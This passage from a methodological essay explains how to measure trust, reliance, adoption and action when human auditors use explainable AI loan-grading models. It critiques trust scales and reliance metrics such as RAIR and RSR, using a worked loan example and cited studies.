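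A scale's factor structure describes which items have answers that rise and fall together. A factor is an unobserved quantity that would explain this shared variation, and factor analysis estimates how many factors are needed to explain the answers. A single average summarises a one-factor scale fairly well, but on a two-factor scale, people with opposite patterns of answers can have the same average.

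Construct validity is the extent to which a score reflects trust and not something else. One item in Jian's scale concerns how familiar people are with the system, but an auditor may know a model well because it has failed so often. Scharowski and colleagues found that this item shared only about a quarter of its variation with the scale's factors, and they recommend dropping it. Hoffman's scale has a similar weakness. The version in *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (Sunny, 2025) includes an item about whether the tool works quickly, but a fast model can still grade loans badly.

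Researchers also test validity by checking whether scores differ between systems that deserve different levels of trust. Scharowski and colleagues showed each of their 1,485 participants two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car, with one AI working and the other failing. On the trust items of Jian's scale, the working chatbot scored 4.53 out of 7 and the failing one 1.78. This was an easy test, since the failing chatbot answered that 50 is larger than 5,000. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also found large differences, but its participants read descriptions of systems that performed well or badly. Neither study shows that scores would also be lower for a system whose flaw users have to discover themselves, such as a loan model that overvalues old office buildings.

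### Whether trust and distrust are one dimension or two

Jian and colleagues treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of one scale, because people who gave high ratings on one gave low ratings on the other. But the two might vary separately. An auditor who has never used a loan model may neither trust nor distrust it much, while one who has caught it misgrading loans may have little trust and a lot of distrust. A single trust score could be the same for both, even though the first needs evidence about how the model performs and the second may need a better model.

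Scharowski and colleagues found that a single factor fitted Jian's 12 items poorly. One of their measures of fit was RMSEA, on which zero is perfect and values below 0.06 count as good. The one-factor model scored 0.157. Separating trust from distrust and dropping two items improved this to 0.110, which is still poor, although two other measures were acceptable. One of the dropped items, about being wary of the AI, was related almost equally to both factors. Hoffman's eight items fitted a single factor much better, with an RMSEA of 0.073.

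The researchers chose the two-factor version after exploring the same answers they then used to test it, which tends to make the result look stronger than it is. But studies of other samples also found two factors, including a 2008 study of automation by Spain and colleagues and a 2023 study by Perrig, Scharowski and Brühlmann of an AI that valued property. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* found two factors in one sample of 270 people and confirmed them in another.

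Across all the videos, trust and distrust scores had a correlation of −0.67, partly because the failing systems lowered trust and raised distrust. Among people who watched the same video, the correlation was only about −0.4, calculated from the published means and standard deviations. The same calculation gives a correlation of about 0.87 between the two trust scales, Jian's and Hoffman's. If distrust were simply the absence of trust, its correlation with trust should have been almost as strong as the one between the two trust scales.

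The wording of the items might explain why trust and distrust appeared as two factors. All the distrust items are negative statements and all the trust items are positive ones, and some people agree or disagree with negative statements for reasons unrelated to their meaning. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* acknowledges that this could have produced the two factors, or that both could belong to a broader kind of trust. A fairer test would include negatively worded trust items and positively worded distrust items.

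The same paper nevertheless averages all 12 items into one score, on the grounds that their high consistency suggests they measure a similar thing. Consistency is weak evidence for this, because a scale with two distinct parts can also have a high alpha. If seven trust items and five distrust items correlated at 0.7 within each group and 0.4 between groups, alpha would be about 0.93.

Scharowski and colleagues accept that their study cannot settle whether trust is one-dimensional. Evaluators do not have to settle this, because they can report the trust and distrust averages separately, and anyone who prefers a single score can still calculate one.

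### How to give the questionnaire

Participants should rate their trust in the model before they use it and again afterwards. In *Painting the black box white* (2022), an experiment with readers of electrocardiograms (heart tracings), novices and experts did not differ significantly in their trust at the start. By the end, the novices trusted the AI significantly more than the experts did. A final rating alone would not have shown whether this difference existed at the start or developed during the study.

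People's initial ratings of trust in an AI mostly reflect what they expect of machines. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* found that a general tendency to trust machines often predicted trust in a particular AI, but a tendency to trust other people mostly did not. An evaluator with few auditors can measure their general trust in machines at the start and adjust for it in the analysis.

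Questionnaires need separate questions about the model and the explanation, because an excellent explanation may lower trust in the model by exposing a defect. The answers may still be related. Among the electrocardiogram readers, ratings of the explanations' quality correlated at 0.71 with final trust in the AI, but only at 0.27 with initial trust. Good explanations may have increased trust, or people who had come to like the system may have rated everything about it more generously.

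A high satisfaction rating may also reflect only a feeling of understanding, because people sometimes overestimate how well they understand complex systems. In the chess experiment, people were about as satisfied with placebo explanations as with useful ones. *Metrics for Explainable AI* notes that asking people to explain the system in their own words can correct the overestimate. It also suggests asking them to predict the system's output, state their confidence and justify the prediction. An evaluator could ask auditors to do this for two or three loans before they rate the explanation.

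The questionnaire should also name the task. Scharowski and colleagues describe a person who has good reason to trust a chatbot to write poems and to distrust it as a source of scientific references. If asked about "the AI", that person has to average the two. For the loan model, the instructions could say, "Answer about the model's grades for commercial property loans." Naming the task in the instructions avoids rewording the items, which can change what the scale measures.

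Single questions written for one study are best avoided. One answer contains more random error than an average of several, nobody has checked what a new question measures, and its results are hard to compare with those of other studies. If time allows only a few questions, the three-item form is a better choice. One question may still be enough for a simple check, such as when Scharowski and colleagues used one to confirm that people saw the failing systems as riskier.

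Even a well-tested scale may work differently with auditors. *An Overview of Empirical Evaluation of Explainable AI (Xai)* (2024) advises researchers to state the range of users and settings in which others have validated a measure. The recent tests of Jian's and Hoffman's scales with AI relied largely on members of the US public recruited online. Few audit studies will have enough participants for a new factor analysis, but researchers can publish each person's answers to each item so that others can combine answers across studies.

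### Why higher trust is not always better

If researchers count every increase in trust as a success, they will rate the most persuasive explanation highest, whether or not the model deserves the trust. One item in Hoffman's scale is about whether users can count on the tool to be correct all the time. Users who strongly agree raise the trust score, even though they are wrong if the model ever makes mistakes.

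To detect this problem, the study should include at least one model that deserves little trust. In the invented example below, auditors rate an accurate loan model and an inaccurate one from 1 to 7.

| What auditors see | Trust in accurate model | Trust in inaccurate model | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade only | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Grade and persuasive explanation | 5.5 | 5.0 | 5.25 | 0.5 |
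| Grade and revealing explanation | 5.0 | 2.5 | 3.75 | 2.5 |

The persuasive explanation has the highest average but makes it harder to tell the models apart. The revealing explanation lowers average trust and is the better of the two. The evaluator should therefore compare the gaps:

change in discrimination = gap with explanation − gap without explanation

The gap between auditors' trust ratings of an accurate and an inaccurate model is more useful than the level of either rating, because nobody knows what rating a model with 90% accuracy deserves. But if different auditors rate each model, detecting a change in this gap takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large difference between two groups. A repeated-measures design, in which each auditor rates both models and half start with the inaccurate one, needs fewer people.

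In Sunny's experiment, people assessed loan applications with two models, one about 90% accurate and the other about 65%. They saw no explanation, a list of important inputs, a contextual explanation or one they could query. Average trust rose in that order, from 2.98 to 4.22 on a five-point scale. Each average combines both models, so it does not show whether explanations helped people tell the accurate model from the inaccurate one. Sunny reports that participants were more accepting of the inaccurate model when they could interpret or challenge its reasoning, and that experts' trust matched the models' quality better.

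The study had only 15 participants, or about four for each type of explanation. Sunny says this is enough to detect a medium effect, but the formula given earlier for comparing two groups requires about 63 people per group to detect an effect of 0.5. The ranking of the explanations is therefore little more than a hypothesis for a larger study to test.

### Whether explanations raise stated trust

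On average, people seem to trust AI systems slightly more when the systems are more explainable. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) searched three databases and kept 90 of 1,305 records. They found a pooled correlation of about 0.19 between explainability and trust, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.17 to 0.22. The abstract describes this correlation as moderate, but the paper's own scale defines correlations between 0.1 and 0.3 as weak. Squaring the correlation shows that differences in explainability account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

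The studies disagreed considerably, with about 78% of the variation in their results beyond what chance would produce (I²). The paper's estimate of how much the true correlations vary implies that most would lie between almost zero and nearly 0.4. Explanations may therefore have almost no effect on trust in one setting and a moderate effect in another, and an audit firm cannot tell from the pooled figure which setting it is in.

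If every study had compared two equal groups, a correlation of 0.19 would correspond to a standardized difference of about 0.4. Haag's estimate of the effect of explanations on task performance, compared with AI advice alone, was 0.09. The comparison is rough because the two analyses cover different studies, but it gives no reason to expect performance to improve as much as trust does.

The estimate from Atf and Lewis is less certain than its narrow confidence interval suggests. The paper does not separate experiments that changed the explanation from surveys in which people rated how explainable a system was. In a survey, people who already trust a system may rate it as more explainable, so the two ratings could correlate even if explanations had no effect on trust. The paper also lists 30 of the 90 studies as using methods such as interviews and observation, but does not explain how these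 yielded correlations. Some of its statistics are inconsistent, with two different test values for what appears to be the same result. A small positive association is plausible, but the exact size deserves little weight.

Differences between questionnaires make such pooling difficult. In a 2024 review of 73 user studies of explanations, only 19 shared an evaluation framework with another study in the sample. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* cites a review that found 30 separate scales for trust in technology, as well as many single questions. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the wording of the questionnaires they borrow. When one study finds that explanations raise trust and another finds no effect, the reason may be that the explanations differ or that the scores mean different things.

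### What the scores can tell an evaluator

Stated trust can help predict whether people will choose to use a model. In the first two experiments in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, trust scores and background variables together explained more than 70% of the variation in people's intentions to use a system. The trust scores added predictive power beyond age, education, general tendencies to trust and the quality of the system. The 70% figure probably overstates how well trust predicts actual use, because people stated their intentions in the same survey, immediately after rating their trust. All three intention items were also about following the system's recommendation, which is close to trusting it. Predicting use matters most where use is voluntary, because auditors must run a tool that their firm requires whether or not they trust it.

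Distrust scores can reveal problems that an average trust score would hide, but Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that only 6% of papers on human-AI interaction measure distrust. If most auditors in a pilot study report little distrust but those who specialise in property loans report a lot, the evaluator should ask the specialists which grades they doubted. They may have found a real defect in the model. If so, an explanation that reduced their distrust would do harm.

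Ratings also help interpret behaviour. Suppose two auditors each accept 90 of a model's 100 grades. One reports high trust, while the other reports high distrust and says there was no time to check the grades. Training in the model's weaknesses might help the first auditor, but the second needs more time.

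## Measuring reliance and whether it was appropriate

An auditor who accepts 90 of a model's 100 loan grades may have reached most of those grades alone. Counting acceptances doesn't show how much the model influenced the auditor, or whether that influence helped. Researchers also need to know what the auditor would have decided without the model, and most of them ask the auditor.

### Deciding before and after the advice

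In a concurrent protocol, participants see the case and the model's advice together and decide once. In a sequential protocol, they decide alone, see the advice, then decide again. The sequential protocol comes from older research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" but makes the final decision. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance. Twenty used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one, including some that used both.

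Suppose an auditor grades 100 loans as either "pass" or "substandard", and a model grades the same loans and is right on 80. The auditor's first grade is right on 56 of those 80 and on 14 of the other 20, or 70 in all. The auditor then sees the model's grades and may revise. The auditor's first grade, the model's grade and the auditor's final grade can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible combinations. The table counts the loans in each combination, first when the model gives only a grade and then when it adds an explanation.

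| First grade | Model's grade | Final grade | Loans, grade only | Loans, with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 56 | 56 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 12 | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 12 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 | 6 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | 6 |

The auditor ends up right on 78 loans with only the grade and on 80 with the explanation, the same number the model gets right alone. In this example, the auditor's answer changes only among the 38 loans on which the auditor and the model first disagreed. The model was right on 24 of those and the auditor on 14.

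### What each measure counts and misses

Researchers have turned these counts into several measures. The percentages below come from the same 100 loans.

| Measure | Formula | Grade only | With explanation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Final grades that match the model's ÷ all grades | 78% | 88% | Whether the auditor already agreed, and whether the model was right |
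| Switch fraction | Switches to the model's grade ÷ first grades that differed from it | 42% | 68% | Whether the switches were improvements |
| Over-reliance | Wrong model grades accepted ÷ all wrong model grades | 50% | 70% | Whether the auditor had made the same mistake alone |
| Under-reliance | Right model grades rejected ÷ all right model grades | 15% | 7.5% | How often the auditor needed the advice |
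| Relative AI reliance (RAIR) | Switches from a wrong grade to the model's right one ÷ cases where the auditor was first wrong and the model right | 0.50 | 0.75 | Any harm from wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance (RSR) | Right grades kept against wrong advice ÷ cases where the auditor was first right and the model wrong | 0.71 | 0.43 | Any benefit from right advice |

Agreement with the AI is the easiest measure of reliance to collect and the least informative. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed four medical studies with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. Clinicians and AI agreed on as many as 81% of decisions, but the AI's effect on the quality of those decisions varied widely between the studies.

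Over-reliance can be calculated with different formulas. In an appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis divide the number of correct first answers that people abandoned for wrong advice by the number of cases where the first answer differed from the advice. For the grade-only auditor, that gives 4 ÷ 38, or 11%, while the formula in the table gives 50%. Dividing the same four loans by the 14 on which the auditor was initially right and the model was wrong gives 29%. A reader has to check the denominators before comparing over-reliance rates from different papers.

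None of these measures suits a numerical estimate such as a loan-loss reserve. For numbers, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

If an auditor first puts the reserve at $10 million, sees the model's $14 million and settles on $13 million, the weight of advice is the $3 million change divided by the $4 million gap, or 0.75. This doesn't show whether the auditor moved closer to the truth. Because the formula ignores signs, an auditor who moved away from the model to $7 million would also score 0.75. The weight is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, and for a choice between two grades it can only be 0 or 1.

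The audit seniors who reviewed the bank's reserve gave no first estimate, but the bank's own figure can roughly stand in for one. Where the bank had used a highly structured method, the seniors' average adjustments correspond to weights of 0.40 for the AI system and 0.71 for the human specialists.

When the true number becomes known, the error in the estimate is more useful than the weight. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025), ten sonographers estimated gestational age from images. Seeing the model's predictions cut their average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. Adding explanations cut it to 14.3 days, but this further improvement was not statistically significant, and some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them.

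### RAIR and RSR

*Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) as a pair because neither is enough alone. An auditor who always switched to the model's advice would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and one who never switched would have the reverse. The measures leave out the four combinations in which the person's first decision and the advice agree. If the final decision also agrees, it is unclear whether the person relied on the model or on their own judgement. If the person instead rejects the answer that both had given, the change is hard to describe as reliance on either.

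Together the two rates determine the final accuracy, provided that the auditor keeps every grade the model agrees with:

loans graded correctly = 56 + (24 × RAIR) + (14 × RSR)

The numbers 24 and 14 depend on how accurate the model is, so the same behaviour can help with one model and harm with another. Suppose the model were right on only 60 of the 100 loans, and the auditor were still right on 70% of the loans the model got right and 70% of those it got wrong. Both would be right on 42 loans, only the model on 18 and only the auditor on 28. With the same RAIR and RSR as before, the explanation would lower the number of correct grades from 71 to 67.5.

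Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. For each of 16 reviews, participants gave an answer and a confidence rating, saw the AI's prediction, and could then revise both. Half the participants also saw the words that had influenced the prediction most, according to LIME. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers picked reviews so that it was right on exactly half of them, to give everyone plenty of wrong advice.

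| | Prediction only | With highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| RSR | 71.9% | 69.5% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.5% | 53.9% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 53.9% | 56.3% |

The rise in RAIR was borderline significant (p = 0.05) and the fall in RSR was not significant (p = 0.54). The researchers concluded that explanations had reduced under-reliance without simply making people follow the AI more, but the data don't rule out that people simply followed the AI more. The 95% confidence interval for the change in RSR, calculated from the published test statistic, runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so RSR could have fallen by as much as RAIR rose.

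They also read the RSR of 72% in the prediction-only group as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But those participants switched on 30% of the reviews where the AI could have corrected them and on 28% of those where it misled them. They were reluctant to switch at all, and had almost no ability to tell when they should. A quick check for this is:

discrimination = RAIR + RSR − 1

Anyone who switches without regard to whether the advice is right scores about zero, however often they switch. The hotel-review participants scored 0.01 without explanations and 0.08 with them, a small gain at best.

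The auditor in the loan example scores 0.21 with the grade only and 0.18 with the explanation. The explanation made the auditor switch more often but no better at choosing when to switch, and accuracy rose because the model is right more often than the auditor. Schoeffer et al. point out more generally, in *On the Interdependence of Reliance Behavior and Accuracy*, that blindly following advice more often can raise expected accuracy even if people are no better at judging it. If the auditor had chosen at random which grades to switch, going from 16 switches to 26 would have added 2.6 correct loans on average, compared with the actual gain of two.

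*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and by 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, and explanations' effect on how often people followed advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. The paper warns against reading the gain in appropriate reliance as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

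### When one mistake costs more than another

Accuracy treats every wrong grade alike. Suppose instead that each wrong switch, from a right grade to the model's wrong one, costs 5, and that each missed useful switch costs 1:

- **Grade only:** (4 × 5) + (12 × 1) = 32
- **With explanation:** (8 × 5) + (6 × 1) = 46

The explanation raised accuracy from 78% to 80% and raised the loss by 44%. The six loans that the auditor and the model both got wrong would add the same amount to each total, so they do not affect the difference.

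With these costs, an auditor who ignored the model would do better still, losing only 24 by missing 24 useful switches. One who accepted every grade would lose 70, despite being right on 80 loans. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the version with explanations to the worst of the four policies.

The 5 to 1 ratio needs a justification, because two identical wrong grades do the same damage to the accounts however the auditor arrived at them. The ratio would be reasonable if most wrong switches passed a bad loan and most missed switches left a sound loan marked substandard. Schemmer and colleagues also mention an ethical reason to treat the cases differently, which is that it matters whether an AI led someone into a mistake or the person would have made it anyway.

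Evaluators who cannot agree on how to weigh a wrong switch against a missed one can report the ratio at which the explanation starts to do more harm than good. The explanation causes four extra wrong switches and prevents six missed ones, so it is harmful overall if a wrong switch is more than 1.5 times as bad as a missed one. An audit firm may find it easier to judge whether its own ratio is above 1.5 than to give an exact figure.

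### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis sort the 22 experiments into three groups by how they define appropriate reliance. Ten took the traditional view, which compares only the advice and the final decision. Ten took the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which also considers the first decision and uses RAIR and RSR. Two took the dominance view, which Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023) developed in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* to measure how much an AI system influences human judgement, for better or worse.

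The three views put different labels on the same loan. The table gives the six combinations that occur in the example.

| First grade, model, final grade | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
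| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

An auditor might first pass a bad loan, then see the model's "substandard" grade and accept it. The traditional view classes this as appropriate reliance, while the dominance view classes it as over-reliance, though of a beneficial kind. The two views also differ on the six loans where the auditor and the model made the same mistake. The traditional view counts these as over-reliance even though the model did not change the auditor's mind, which is why the grade-only auditor's traditional over-reliance rate is as high as 50%. Failing to catch the model's mistake is still a failure, but RAIR and RSR do not count it.

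Schemmer and colleagues also give a stricter, yes-or-no definition, under which people rely appropriately on an AI only if they do better with it than either they or the AI would do alone. The auditor fails this test both times, judging 78 and then 80 loans correctly when the model alone gets 80 right. The participants in the hotel-review experiment also failed it, because their accuracy with the AI did not differ significantly from their accuracy without it.

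The dominance view measures the harmful side of the AI's influence, automation bias, with an odds ratio:

automation bias = [wrong switches ÷ (N − wrong switches)] × [(N − right grades kept) ÷ right grades kept]

N is the number of cases, and "right grades kept" means right grades kept despite wrong advice. A ratio above 1 means that wrong advice changed right answers more often than it failed to. In the loan example, the ratio rises from 0.38 to 1.36 when the auditor sees the explanation. A matching ratio, which Campagner and colleagues call self-anchoring bias, compares wrong grades kept despite right advice with useful switches. It improves, falling from 1.0 to 0.29. Campagner and colleagues found a value of 6.94 for this second ratio among clinicians reading MRI scans. If both outcomes were fairly rare, those clinicians kept a wrong first answer about seven times as often as they accepted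 the AI's correction.

Campagner and colleagues prefer such ratios partly because RAIR and RSR use only some of the cases, which makes them less precise. This advantage is smaller than it sounds, because automation bias in the example still depends on the same 14 loans as RSR, and dividing the 4 wrong switches by the 10 grades kept gives 0.40, almost the same as 0.38. RAIR and RSR are also easier to explain to an audit firm. Whichever measures researchers choose, publishing all eight counts would let readers calculate the others.

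Almost all the evidence on these measures comes from people with no expertise in the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices, usually crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI instead of a real one. Most measured only a single session, so they don't show how people's use of a model changes over time.

RAIR is especially hard to measure with professionals because they start with fewer wrong answers. If an auditor's first grade is right on 95 of 100 loans, the model's advice can correct at most five. Even the RSR in the loan example depends on only 14 loans, and keeping two more right grades would have raised it from 0.43 to 0.57. Researchers can pool results from many auditors, or select cases on which the model is often wrong, as in the hotel-review experiment. With selected cases, however, auditors may notice how often the model is wrong and rely on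 it less than they would at work.

### Separating how often people switch from when they switch

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual definition leads to contradictions. When a person with an AI does worse than the AI would alone, the person seems to rely on it too little, since accepting all its recommendations would have worked better. Yet researchers who break down the mistakes often blame over-reliance. The grade-only auditor shows the same conflict. The auditor judges 78 loans correctly and the model 80, which suggests under-reliance, but the traditional over-reliance rate is 50% and the under-reliance rate is 15%.

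Their solution is to compare people with an ideal decision-maker who must choose between the person's first answer and the AI's, and who always picks the one more likely to pay off. The comparison uses four quantities:

- **Baseline:** the better of always keeping one's own answer and always following the AI. In the loan example this is 80.
- **Benchmark:** the ideal decision-maker's score. If the ideal auditor could spot every case in which the model was right, this would be 56 + 24 + 14 = 94.
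- **Benchmark at the same switching rate:** the ideal decision-maker's score when forced to switch exactly as often as the real person.
- **Actual score:** 78 with the grade only, 80 with the explanation.

The ideal auditor would switch on 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%. The real auditor switched on 16 (42%) with only the grade, which counts as under-reliance, and on 26 (68%) with the explanation, which counts as over-reliance. If the ideal auditor could make only 16 switches, all would be useful, and 86 loans would be right. If the ideal auditor had to make 26, they would include all 24 useful switches and two wrong ones, and 92 loans would be right.

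| Source of loss | Calculation | Grade only | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance loss: switching at the wrong rate | Benchmark − benchmark at the same rate | 8 loans | 2 loans |
| Discrimination loss: switching on the wrong cases | Benchmark at the same rate − actual score | 8 loans | 12 loans |

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 14 loans, to compare losses across tasks. The explanation moved the auditor close to the right switching rate, cutting reliance loss from 0.57 to 0.14. But it raised discrimination loss from 0.57 to 0.86, because the auditor missed most of the extra gains that a higher rate made possible. An evaluator could also score in money, using the 5-to-1 costs instead of counting correct loans.

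People who switch at the wrong rate may need to know how accurate the model is overall, while those who switch on the wrong cases need help recognising the model's mistakes.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations had not improved the results, and Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. People did follow the AI somewhat too often, but nearly all of the loss in performance came from following it on the wrong questions. If the finding holds elsewhere, explanations that only raise or lower people's general willingness to follow a model address the smaller problem.

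A second reanalysis shows that the design of a study by Lai and Tan left almost no room for people and AI together to outperform the AI alone. The study also used hotel reviews, and its AI was much more accurate than the participants, so even an ideal decision-maker could improve only marginally on always following the AI. Calculating the baseline and benchmark from pilot data would let a firm detect such a problem before committing its auditors' time.

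The framework also implies a limit on what any explanation can achieve. An ideal reader who already knows how the model behaves would learn nothing from an explanation that depends only on the case and the model's advice. Such an explanation can help real readers only by making the useful information easier to see.

Campagner and colleagues object that defining appropriate reliance as the rate at which people follow the AI when they disagree with it leaves out the rejection of wrong advice. This criticism is fair for the rate alone, but it doesn't apply to discrimination loss, which grows each time a person gives up a right answer that an ideal decision-maker, switching equally often, would have kept.

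The benchmark of 94 also has a weakness, because an auditor could reach it only with hindsight on every loan. Guo and colleagues treat such a figure as an upper bound. For a lower bound, they group similar cases and find the best rule for each group. Suppose 20 of the 38 disagreements concern office buildings, on which the model was right eight times, and the other 18 concern other property, on which it was right 16 times. An auditor who knew this pattern would keep their own grade for offices and follow the model for other property. That rule would grade 56 + 12 + 16 = 84 loans correctly. The auditor with the explanation fell four loans short of this benchmark, compared with 14 short of the benchmark of 94.

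### Whether asking for a first answer changes the second

The sequential protocol, in which people make a decision before seeing the advice, could produce behaviour that would not occur at work. Someone who has just committed to a grade may defend it, and someone who has had to think about a loan may examine the advice more closely. Researchers also use an initial decision to try to reduce over-reliance, so requiring one probably changes the reliance being measured.

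Direct evidence on the size of the effect is mixed. Fogliato and colleagues asked people to assess defendants' risk of re-arrest. Some saw the AI's recommendation with the case, and others gave their own assessment before seeing it. The two groups showed no clear difference in accuracy or in the rates of different kinds of error. But Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that the groups' baselines and benchmarks differed, which they took as a reason to reconsider how similar the groups were.

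Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, defend collecting a first answer before people see the advice, because without it researchers cannot separate reliance from a decision the person would have made anyway. Their experiment with 274 people compared highlighted features, examples, and both together. None improved any form of reliance over advice alone. People shown examples, alone or with highlighted features, relied more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the model's predictions easier to understand.

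Evaluators who ask participants for an answer before showing them the AI's advice can check whether this affects the final answers by adding a group that sees the advice immediately. If the two groups' final accuracy matches, asking for a first answer probably did little harm. Evaluators can also avoid asking for two answers by comparing participants who see the advice with a group that works without AI. If 70% of unaided auditors grade a loan correctly, but only 50% do so when they see the model's wrong grade, the advice misled at least a fifth of those who saw it. This comparison measures the net effect on the group, but not how many individuals switched in each direction.

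The best protocol also depends on how the firm will use the model. If auditors will form their own view before opening the tool, the sequential protocol is realistic. If the grade will appear at the top of the loan file, the study needs a concurrent group.

### Right in hindsight and reasonable at the time

Reliance is usually judged by whether the AI's advice turned out to be correct, which can class a sensible decision as inappropriate. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of two loan applications with identical details, for which an AI gives the same advice that the borrower is unlikely to default. One borrower repays and the other defaults, so following the advice counts as appropriate for the first loan and inappropriate for the second, although nobody could have told them apart. In another example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999%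 of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, that is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

They therefore distinguish outcome-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the advice turned out to be right, from strategy-graded reliance, which is judged by whether the AI was more likely than the person to be right. They prefer strategy-graded reliance, but it requires researchers to decide what information the person should have used. On past performance alone, the auditor in the loan example should accept all of the model's grades, because the model is right 80% of the time and the auditor 70%. The 10 cases where the auditor rightly kept their own grade would then count as failures. Many of those cases would count as good judgement if the auditor should have known about the model's trouble with office buildings.

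Judging decisions by their outcomes is easier to defend for groups than for single decisions. If two groups of auditors grade the same loans, an unlucky default affects both equally, so the comparison is still fair. Using planted errors removes most of the luck from the comparison. The outcome of one loan is a poor basis for criticising an individual auditor, and a reviewer should ask what the file showed when the auditor made the decision.

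Fok and Weld also point out that good reliance does not guarantee good decisions. Suppose an AI is right on only 10% of images, but two people can always tell when it is right. Working alone, one classifies 80% of images correctly and the other 50%. With the AI, both rely on it almost perfectly, yet they classify 82% and 55% correctly. A study should therefore report the quality of the final decisions as well as the reliance measures.

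### Judgements without a right answer

Many audit judgements, like the loan-loss reserve, have no known right answer. Two competent partners can disagree, for example, about whether a disclosure is adequate. Researchers therefore cannot calculate RAIR, RSR, over-reliance or under-reliance for these judgements. Raees and Papangelis note that the output of generative AI often has no fixed answer either, and that researchers have mostly used such measures on classification tasks with known answers.

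Lawyers who review AI drafts face a related problem. Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, notes that a reviewer can check a fabricated citation against a database, but can find a relevant precedent that the AI left out only by redoing the research. Likewise, an auditor can check every reason in a model's written justification and still miss the lease that it never mentioned. A study that plants only errors visible in the justification will overestimate how well auditors catch the model's mistakes.

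When a judgement as a whole has no correct answer, researchers can still study the parts that do, such as whether an appraisal is out of date, whether someone has entered a loan twice or whether the model has omitted a guarantee. They can measure auditors' reliance on the model for those points, though it may not predict how auditors weigh the evidence as a whole.

For the overall estimate, a panel of experienced auditors can agree on a reasonable range before the study starts. Researchers can then count how often participants accept advice inside the range and reject advice outside it. The panel may overlook the same things as the participants, so the score measures agreement with professional opinion, not accuracy. Publishing how much the panel members disagreed would help readers judge how far to rely on the range.

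Another method does not require a right answer. The evaluator gives two groups of auditors the same reserve and the same model estimate, but tells one group that the estimate uses current appraisals and the other that it uses appraisals from three years ago. Auditors who respond to the quality of the evidence should give the estimate more weight when they are told the appraisals are current. If an explanation widens the difference in weight of advice between the groups, it has helped auditors distinguish stronger from weaker advice. The result would not show whether either group gave the estimate too much weight overall.

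## Measuring adoption and action

Reliance measures describe how a person responds to one piece of advice. An audit firm also needs to know whether its staff will keep using the model (adoption) and whether an explanation leads them to act on a particular loan, such as by ordering a new appraisal (action). An explanation may achieve one without the other. For example, an auditor who learns that a grade rests on a four-year-old appraisal may order a new one and then stop using the model.

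### What to record

| What the evaluator records | Outcome | How the figure can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of auditors who turn on an optional model | Adoption | They may be copying a manager |
| Highest price people would pay for it | Adoption | People can misjudge what it is worth to them |
| Share still using it after six months, or after a bad error | Adoption | They may have no alternative |
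| Share who let it decide without review | Adoption | They may only want to save effort |
| Further tests, overrides, escalations and corrections per 100 loans | Action | Some steps are needless, and auditors would have taken others anyway |

A questionnaire takes less effort than these records but is less informative. *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (Ben David, Resheff and Tron, 2021) adapted nine items from Hoffman's work, including one on whether the explanation "tells me how to use it". An auditor could agree with that item and never take an extra step on any loan. In the paper's experiment, people who rated the explanations above the median were more likely to take the model's advice on the first day they could, but a week later they were, if anything, less likely to.

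When a firm makes a tool compulsory, the evaluator can still record whether the firm renews it and what users do voluntarily, such as opening the explanations.

### Advice for a lemonade stand

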